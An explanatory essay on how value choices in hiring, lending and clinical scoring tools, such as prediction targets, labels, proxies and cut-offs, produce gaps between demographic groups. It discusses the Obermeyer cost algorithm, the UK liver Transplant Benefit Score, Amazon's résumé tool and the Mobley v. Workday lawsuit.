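# Hiring, lending and clinical scoring tools: how built-in value choices affect demographic groups, and how the tools are monitored and corrected

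## How a scoring tool is built and where value choices enter

A scoring tool is software that gives each person a score or rank, which an employer, lender or health service uses to decide whom to hire, lend to or treat first. Most of these tools are built from records of past cases. Software works out which facts about the people in those records went along with a good outcome, and the tool looks for the same facts in new applicants.

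Before that can happen, somebody has to decide what "turned out well" means, which records to use, which facts the software may consider, and how high a score is high enough. An *encoded value* is any such choice that puts some interests above others, intentionally or not. The effects can fall unevenly on *protected groups*, meaning people who share a characteristic that anti-discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability. These differences usually show up first in the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. If 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants get an interview, the selection rates are 40% and 20%.

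### What to predict

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of a company that wants software to sort applications for its sales team. The managers want personable people but don't know how to measure personability. Sales figures are easy to monitor, so the company has the tool predict how much each applicant would sell. Sales are then the *target*, the quantity the tool is trained to predict. They are a *substitute target* because the managers wanted something else. The tool therefore scores an applicant who is likely to close many deals above one who would sell less but keep customers for years.

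Employers can usually define a "good" employee in many defensible ways, and each can affect protected groups differently. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made this point in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that judges quality by something that depends on distance from work, such as punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further away, they will score worse even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways. In medicine, one US health system used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care, which led to racial gaps that *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) describes as avoidable.

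Passi and Barocas could observe how a company defined its prediction target because one of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist inside a large US e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car finance and sold them to dealers as "leads". CarCorp wanted better leads, and its staff first agreed that a good lead for a dealer was a person whom that dealer would finance, so the job was to match people with dealers. But few dealers shared their approval decisions. CarCorp had a credit score range for about a tenth of its leads, and market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, so a good lead became one with a credit score above 500. Many records were in a 476–525 band that included scores on both sides of that threshold, the models were barely better than chance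 at separating them, and the company halted the project.

The two targets would have affected borrowers differently. With matching, someone with a score of 480 might have found a dealer willing to finance them, while the 500 cutoff excludes that person. The target changed because of the data CarCorp happened to have, and Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely settle such questions with ethics explicitly in mind. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation when they interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. The interviewees would swap one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict, or combine several outcomes into one. Their criteria were validity (whether the target measures what people care about), simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings and the resources required, with no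 separate criterion for the effect on different groups.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that more data only helps a model predict a flawed target more accurately. Even loan default, which looks like a clear-cut target, requires someone to decide how many missed payments count and over what period.

### Whose judgement to copy, and what to look at

A *label* is the recorded value of the target for a past case. When developers choose labels, they choose whose past judgement to trust. At the sales company, the labels are what each current or former employee sold. If managers gave the best territories to men, the women's figures understate their ability, and the tool will rank similar women lower. The tool copies past bias more directly when the label is itself somebody's opinion. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected applicants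 from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A tool trained on those decisions will mark down degrees from those colleges.

Mistakes of this sort are hard to catch later because developers normally test a model on records produced by the same process as its training data. As Passi and Barocas point out, the accuracy figures therefore measure how well the model predicts the label, not how well it predicts the truth.

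The next step is to choose the *inputs*, the pieces of information about a person that the tool uses to compute the score. The reputation of an applicant's university is free to read off a résumé, but it may indicate very little about job skills. Members of some protected groups also graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable people among them. More detailed information would help, but Barocas and Selbst note that employers may find it too expensive to collect. Using reputation instead is a value choice that puts the employer's savings above accuracy for people with unusual backgrounds.

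Developers also choose which people the tool will score, a group that *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the prediction universe. CarCorp's business analyst blamed the failure there on this choice. The analyst argued that it is fairly easy to tell good credit from bad across the whole population, but that nearly everyone in CarCorp's records had bad credit, for thousands of reasons that the data did not capture.

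Training is the most mechanical step. An algorithm adjusts the weight on each input until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, usually on average over all the cases. Averaging is also a value choice, because a group that supplies 5% of the records has only about 5% of the influence on the result. If a company's few successful older employees have different credentials from its many successful younger ones, the model will give weight mostly to the younger employees' credentials.

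### Where to draw the line

Someone has to set a *cut-off* before a score can be used to make decisions. Any cut-off will reject some people who would have done well and accept some who will not, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on a default. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, the expected gain is 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and the expected loss is 9,000 × *p*. These are equal when *p* = 0.1, so a lender that considers only its own money refuses everyone whose risk is above 10%. Almost nine in ten of the people just above that cutoff would have repaid. The calculation leaves out the harm to them, who may, for example, be unable to buy a car they need for work. If the lender counted that harm as an extra $1,000 cost for each wrong refusal, the cutoff would rise to about 18%.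 A hospital that screens for a dangerous illness will usually flag patients even at low risk and accept many false alarms, because missing a sick patient is worse than an unnecessary examination.

The cut-off itself can be disputed in court. In a case about hiring at the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* addressed how an employer must justify the cut-off score on an entry-level test that had a disparate impact by sex.

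Finally, the score goes either to a person, who can overrule it, or to an automatic rule. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first report by Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored the online lending platform Upstart, describes risks in both. A loan officer with discretion can act on prejudice. An automatic rule removes that discretion, but it can reproduce years of discrimination through neutral-looking criteria, and its opacity makes discrimination harder for an applicant to detect or challenge.

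### Why deleting race or sex does not equalise outcomes

Leaving race and sex out of the inputs, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, does not make a tool fair, and a small invented example shows why.

A lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, all equally able to repay, half from Group A and half from Group B. Most of Group A live in the North postcode and most of Group B in the South. The lender's loan officers favoured Group A, approving 60% of its applicants and 30% of Group B's, and never looked at postcodes. They approved 270 of 500 applicants (54%) in the North and 180 of 500 (36%) in the South. The lender deletes the column that records group membership and trains a tool on the officers' decisions, with postcode as the only input. It sets the cut-off at a predicted 50% chance of approval and runs the tool on 1,000 new applicants, split between the groups and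 postcodes in the same proportions.

| | Group A, North | Group B, North | Group A, South | Group B, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Officers' approvals | 240 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Tool's approvals | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The tool has no information about anyone's group, yet it selects 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. This gap is wider than the officers' because the cut-off turned a slight tendency to favour people from the North into a rule that selects everyone from the North and no one else.

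Postcode is a *proxy* in this example, meaning an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. In both postcodes, the officers approved 60% of Group A applicants and 30% of Group B applicants, so postcode predicts their decisions only because it predicts group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives a lending example in which a bank's model uses a recent change of surname and the number of joint accounts, which predict default only because they are associated with divorce. In hiring, schools and extracurricular activities can act as proxies for sex after the developer has removed it from the inputs, according to *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026).

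Many developers also try to delete the proxies for a protected characteristic. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) reports that financial institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. It also separates simple proxies, which are single inputs, from complex ones, where several inputs reveal the characteristic only in combination. A list of forbidden variables will not catch these combinations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of one.

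Inputs that are both informative and correlated with demographic group pose a harder problem. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover, found that distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors. It dropped the input because residential segregation ties distance to race, while other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful an input must be to justify keeping it despite the correlation.

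A tool with no detectable proxies for race can still approve racial groups at different rates. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of the Upstart monitorship, reports that the monitor had found lower approval rates for Black applicants but no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were acting as close proxies for race. The monitor's tests could not rule out proxies that form inside the model when inputs interact. But ordinary credit criteria often produce gaps too, because groups differ in how much credit history they have been able to build.

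### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has separate names for these two worries. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It does not require ill will, so a lender that adds race to its model with good intentions still commits it. Using a close proxy for race may also count as disparate treatment. *Disparate impact* means that a facially neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

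The idea of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. A power company had required workers to hold a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both shut out Black workers disproportionately. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the lack of discriminatory intent did not save such a practice. Courts now ask three questions in order:

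1. Does the practice cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate need?
3. If it does, is there a *less discriminatory alternative*, which for a scoring tool means another model that serves the same need with a smaller gap?

In an employment case, the complainant must prove the first and third points, and the employer must prove the second. The postcode lender would have trouble with the first two, because its selection rates are 80% and 20% and its tool predicts what biased officers would have done, which is not an obvious business need. If the lender said it needed to predict repayment, a model trained to predict repayment would serve that need better. Since everyone in the example is equally able to repay, that model should largely eliminate the gap.

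There is a dispute over how much of this test federal agencies will still apply. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets it narrowly for employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, NCLC, a consumer-law group, describes a federal rule that drops the test for credit and a pending lawsuit against that rule.

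### A gap, its cause, and whether it is wrong

People who argue about scoring tools often fail to separate whether a gap exists, what caused it, and whether it is unjust or unlawful. In Texas, for example, state officials used a point system to score developers' applications for tax credits to build low-income housing. A nonprofit complained that too many credits went to Black inner-city neighbourhoods, which kept Dallas segregated. Officials had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where under 10% of residents were white, against 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The cause of this gap was much less clear. One appeals judge observed that federal law might have left the state no meaningful choice, in which case the state would not be liable. The Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.*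 (2015) then confirmed that liability requires showing that a policy caused the statistical gap, and suggested that the dispute might be only about which of two reasonable housing strategies to prefer.

Finding the cause of a gap between groups requires measuring how much of it comes from inputs that are legitimately relevant to the task. A ranking may differ by sex only because education does, or it may place a woman below a man with identical qualifications, and the raw selection rates look the same in both cases. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) proposes testing whether an association with group membership remains after accounting for the relevant inputs. He also warns that equal rates are weak evidence of fairness, because a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel. In very small groups,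 an apparent gap may be noise.

Those adjustments help find the cause of a gap between groups, but they undermine the check for whether a gap exists. Relman Colfax argues that a reviewer who compares only applicants with similar credit criteria has assumed that the criteria are justified and that no better alternative exists.

Whether a gap between groups is wrong is a separate question, and it can be harder to answer when the tool is accurate. Barocas and Selbst point out that some models discriminate because they are "too good", meaning that they correctly detect that a trait the employer wants is unevenly spread across groups, often because of earlier disadvantage. They also note that disparate-impact law does not clearly resolve such cases. A person could accept that the result is lawful and still consider it unjust.

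The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite view, treating disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent. On this view, a gap is a violation only if discrimination was likely intended. The office also argues that pressure to close gaps pushes employers into deciding by race. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it, and lost in the Supreme Court. The *Griggs* court had focused on the effect on workers, reasoning that a test that has little to do with the job keeps people out of work whatever the employer intended.

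## Clinical prioritisation: when the predicted quantity is not the need

Health services often can't treat everyone who would benefit from a treatment, so they have to decide who comes first. Most people would want that decision to depend on how ill someone is, or on how much the treatment would help. Medical records don't measure either directly, so the developers of a ranking tool have to choose something they can measure instead. Two tools used on real patients show how much can depend on this choice. One ranked Americans for extra care by how much their care was likely to cost. The other ranks people in the UK for donated livers by how much longer a transplant would keep them alive, but counts only the next five years.

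### Ranking patients by cost

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, mainly to prevent emergencies. The tools that choose these patients assume that people with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Autor (2025) explains in the lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. If that assumption is right, choosing patients only requires predicting need.

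*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool of this kind that affected millions of patients. Companies usually keep the workings of such tools secret, but the researchers had the tool's inputs, its prediction target and its scores for patients at one health system, along with those patients' later health records and bills.

The study used about 100,000 risk scores, one per patient per year. All the patients were insured, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people. The tool computed each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Unlike some older equations for kidney function, it did not use race. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile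 and asked primary care doctors to consider the others above the 55th.

If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions and found that Black patients had more than White patients with the same score. Black patients also had worse test results at a given score for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Clinical trial data imply that differences of that size raise the death rate by 7.6% and 30% respectively.

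The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They swapped a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors had already recorded, whereas a real tool has to predict illness and will make mistakes. The 46.5% figure is therefore a better measure of the gap than of what a replacement tool would achieve.

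### How accurate predictions of cost went wrong

The tool predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and did so well for both groups. Actual spending at the median score was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% of scores it was $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only calibration, meaning whether predictions matched outcomes in each group, would have found little wrong.

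The problem was that care for Black patients cost less than care for equally ill White patients. The average difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

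In an invented example, White patients cost $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, Black patients cost $1,600, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five, even if every prediction is exactly correct.

Autor makes the same point in general terms. If *N* is a patient's true need and *L* is the label, measured on the same scale, the mean of *L* − *N* can be zero across all patients but negative for Black patients and positive for White patients. Testing the tool against *L* cannot reveal this error, and leaving out race doesn't remove it, because last year's bills and procedures already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

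Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other explanations, drawing on earlier research. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic because of transport, work or child care. Race may also affect spending directly, through doctors' perceptions of Black patients or through patients' distrust of the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they had a Black doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each explanation contributed to the lower spending.

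The developer's choice to predict cost was normal. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. But care management reduces spending mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost is therefore a doubtful target even for a health system whose main aim is to save money.

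### Changing the target

To test different targets, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model was also reasonably good at finding patients with high values of the other two outcomes. Using a model trained on a different target reduced performance most for total cost. The 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the weaker of the other two. A health system that switched targets would therefore lose some, but far from all, of its ability to find expensive patients.

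The researchers also took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the existing inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

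This is good evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because little else about the model changed. It is weaker evidence about what happened to patients, because the 84% comes from rescoring existing records. At the time of the paper, the researchers and the developer were still working on a version that could be included in a future release.

### Ranking patients for a liver

Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK went first to the local transplant centre, which gave priority to the sickest patient with a compatible blood group and body size. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, set up a working group to compare other systems. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that tested three principles against the existing arrangements. Allocation by need favours the sickest patient, by utility the patient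 who would do best after a transplant, and by benefit the patient for whom a transplant makes the most difference. In the simulation, allocation by benefit did best at reducing deaths on the waiting list and increasing total years of life.

The resulting scheme began in March 2018 and covers livers donated after brain death. Individual centres still distribute livers donated after circulatory death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from each transplanted liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

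For most patients, the order depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, explain that it combines two statistical models built from national records. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. Together they use 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor. The score is the difference between the two predictions:

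Transplant Benefit Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the highest score receives the offer, and if it is declined the liver goes to the next person on the list. The formula disadvantages young people, even though they have more years to gain. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why. Both predictions stop at five years, so the score leaves out any life a patient gains after that.

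Consider an invented pair of patients, aged 30 and 65, who are waiting for the same liver.

| Average years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifetime, with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Whole lifetime, without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Lifetime gain | 32 | 11 |
| Next five years only, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years only, without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
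| Five-year gain | 2 | 3.5 |

A transplant would give the 30-year-old 32 more years of life and the 65-year-old 11. Counting only the first five years reduces those gains to 2 years and 3.5 years, so the 65-year-old gets the liver. The 30-year-old would come first only if they were so ill that they could expect to live less than a year without a transplant.

The 4.5 in both columns is realistic. About 85% of UK patients survive five years after a transplant, so Narayanan and colleagues calculate that most groups have an expected survival of around 4.5 years within the five-year window. The score subtracts each person's expected survival without a transplant from nearly the same number, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon they would die without one. In practice, the score mostly measures need, although its designers chose it as a measure of benefit.

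Some people would choose the 65-year-old because they think livers should go to whoever is closest to death, and the 30-year-old may live long enough to receive another offer. But if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, choosing the 65-year-old gives up 21 years.

### Why the limit was five years, and what it did

The designers used five years because they did not have data for longer periods. CarCorp, the company that sold car-finance leads, had settled on its credit score threshold for much the same reason. But here a patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why this warning had no effect. They note that official descriptions of the scheme emphasised the list of inputs, and they suspect that people wrongly expect to find discrimination there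 instead of in the target.

The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Meredith had learned of the score by accident. She found that doctors could not override it and patients could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that no one under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

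In 2024, researchers tested how age affects the benefit score, using data from 1,808 patients assessed by the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. They combined the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data to calculate the scores. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity, with a median of 56 in both groups. Yet the median benefit score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

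The difference in these scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. The model predicted nearly the same survival after a transplant for both groups, 1,599 and 1,573 days, not far below the five-year maximum of about 1,826. An older patient could reach a score that would probably bring an offer before being ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach one. This supports Trivedi's complaint about the direction of the effect, although the finding is about "many" younger patients and the complaint said "no one".

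These results come from a model of one unit's patients, so they do not show who actually received livers or whether the older patients really would have died so much sooner. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might have made the predictions less accurate. Individual deaths are hard to predict in any case. Autor describes research on Medicare patients in which fewer than 10% of those who died within a year had a predicted risk above 50% at the start of that year. People waiting for a liver are much sicker than the average Medicare patient, which may make their deaths easier to predict, but we can still infer little about a particular pair of people from a difference of several hundred days between two averages.

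### The designers' defence

Allen and colleagues defend the scheme by citing its results. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival measured from the date of joining the list improved. Survival after transplantation did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages as livers moved from younger patients to older ones, so older patients had been at greater risk under the previous arrangements.

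Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than the one it replaced, but they question whether the benefit calculation was the reason. The score may have been better at finding patients in danger. The UK also switched from regional to national offers at the same time, which would have helped very sick people in areas that had been short of livers. Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot separate these effects.

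Later figures are less clear than the early ones. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, tracks the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since, so not every period has been better than before. The pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this time. An overall death rate also couldn't settle the argument about age, because it can fall while young people spend longer on the list, too ill to work or start a family.

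### Patients with cancer

The score's treatment of cancer was also a problem, as Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, and for most of the scheme's first three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through it.

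The designers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using separate sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients in the cancer records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then look sensible to someone reading its coefficients, who would see the absurd result only by running the same imaginary patient through both.

A reader's comment on the essay points to a reply by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a reason to give such patients lower priority, but it does not explain why cancer should lengthen anyone's predicted survival without a transplant.

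NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022, before the letter appeared, to correct the disadvantage to cancer patients. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the model for patients without cancer, but neither update changed the five-year limit.

### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant formally examined the limit when it reviewed the whole scheme. Patient charities asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, consider quality of life, and publish the calculation after peer review, according to PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties.

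The review committee presented its draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on the draft, describes a simpler score based on need that includes quality of life and clinical factors beyond the current severity score. The committee also recommended that the calculation no longer use age without adjustment, and that patients be able to appeal and have a tool to calculate their own priority. PSC Support backed these proposals but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

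The proposals would extend the time limit, but they would also largely abandon ranking by predicted benefit and return to ranking by need. This would lower the priority of a patient who is less ill but has decades to gain. The proposals should still help many young patients, because the younger and older groups in Edinburgh had the same median severity, and a score based mainly on severity would rank them about equally.

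Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of that year that the committee had finished its work and that implementation would come next. One of the two people leading it is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on cancer.

### Diagnostic models and the lack of evidence from practice

Both the cost tool and the liver score were in use when researchers found their faults, but most recent research on bias in clinical software concerns models tested on stored data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications from January 2019 to August 2026, and only seven described monitoring a model's fairness after it went into use.

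The gaps in those tests can be large. On two public collections of chest X-rays, the share of sick patients whom a model correctly identified differed by 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race. Several studies found that models missed disease more often in Black patients, women and younger people. In a pooled analysis for skin conditions, the chance that a model would rank a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it was 89% for lighter skin and 82% for darker skin. These figures don't measure what happened to patients in a clinic, where a doctor might catch the model's mistake or defer to it.

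Alluhaibi also sorted the causes of bias that the publications reported. Unrepresentative data made up 38%, and problems with labels, including substitute targets, made up 19%. The 19% may be too low because the review left out clinical tasks other than diagnosis, as well as studies of private data that could not be related to a public benchmark, and so would tend to miss tools like the cost predictor. Researchers who use a public dataset also usually accept its labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could see that cost was a poor label only because they had blood tests and diagnoses to compare with the bills.

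## Résumé filters that learn from past hiring

Many résumé filters learn from employers' past opinions of applicants, whereas the cost tool learned from bills. Employers used such filters before language models could process résumés. The simplest way to turn a résumé into inputs is to record which terms on a list it contains, ignoring their order and most of their meaning. Some filters learn from labels, such as whether the employer hired the person or how a recruiter rated them. The software gives each term a weight, positive if past applicants who used the term did better than those who didn't, and scores a new applicant by adding the weights of the terms in their résumé.

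Other filters compare the résumé with the job posting and score how well the skills match. This comparison doesn't require past hiring decisions, but whoever writes the posting chooses the criteria. An unnecessary requirement can exclude people, much as the diploma rule did in *Griggs*.

### How a word gets a negative weight

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, all equally good at the job. Its managers hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women, so 240 of the 270 hires were men. The employer leaves sex out of the inputs and has the software weight each résumé word separately. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of being hired with the word to the odds without it.

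| Word | Men who used it | Women who used it | Hired, with the word | Hired, without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| women's | 0 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 6 of 40 (15%) | 264 of 960 (27.5%) | −0.77 |
| executed | 320 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 99 of 340 (29%) | 171 of 660 (26%) | +0.16 |
| Java | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 135 of 500 (27%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 0 |

A woman who mentions a women's football team now scores lower than if she had left it out. "Executed" gets a positive weight only because men use it more often. Java may be the one useful skill in the table, but it gets no weight because the managers hired people with and without it at the same rate.

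The negative weight comes from the managers' lower hiring rate for women. If they had hired 30% of each sex, 80% of the hires would still have been men, but the weight on "women's" would have been zero.

That reassurance doesn't apply to filters that compare an employer's staff with a general pool of people and give higher scores for whatever distinguishes the staff. Even with equal hiring rates, only 12 of the 300 hires (4%) would have "women's" on their résumés. In a pool that was half women, about 10% of people would, so the word would still count against an applicant.

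### Amazon's experimental tool

Amazon had this problem with a tool it began building in 2014. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for particular job functions and locations. Each model used about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

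The models looked for patterns in résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code in various languages.

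Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that searching for résumés like those in the training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. This describes a filter that rewards resemblance to current staff well. A filter that compares hired applicants with rejected ones would penalise the word "women's" only if the employer had also hired a smaller share of the women who used it than of other applicants. Dastin's sources described the résumés used to train Amazon's tool but not how they were labelled, so the tool could have been either kind of filter.

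Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. In the invented example, deleting "women's" still leaves "executed" in the employer's model, and Amazon had tens of thousands of terms to check.

Amazon ended the project only partly because of bias. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company kept a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles.

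Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Dastin's article gives no selection rates, so it is unclear how large the penalty was or whether it kept any woman from being hired.

### The lawsuit against Workday

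Amazon built its own tool, but many employers buy theirs. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, and its screening features are the subject of *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and got none. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a filter could infer both his race and his approximate age from one line. He also points to how fast some of the rejections came. The insurer Unum rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 one morning. That suggests automation, but not necessarily a tool that learns, because a simple rule such as a required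 licence can also reject someone overnight.

Workday argued that the employment laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can become an agent when employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. Her example was a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone from historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know this would not be discriminating intentionally, so if vendors were exempt, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

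Under Lin's ruling, Workday is not liable as an agent if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose. Lin compared that situation to an employer sorting applicants by age in a spreadsheet. She also found that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, meaning a company that finds workers for employers. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish what Workday's software does.

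### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective, a joint lawsuit that people have to opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday on or after 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the employer must have received that result unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. Workday objected that its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if the software never rejects people by itself.

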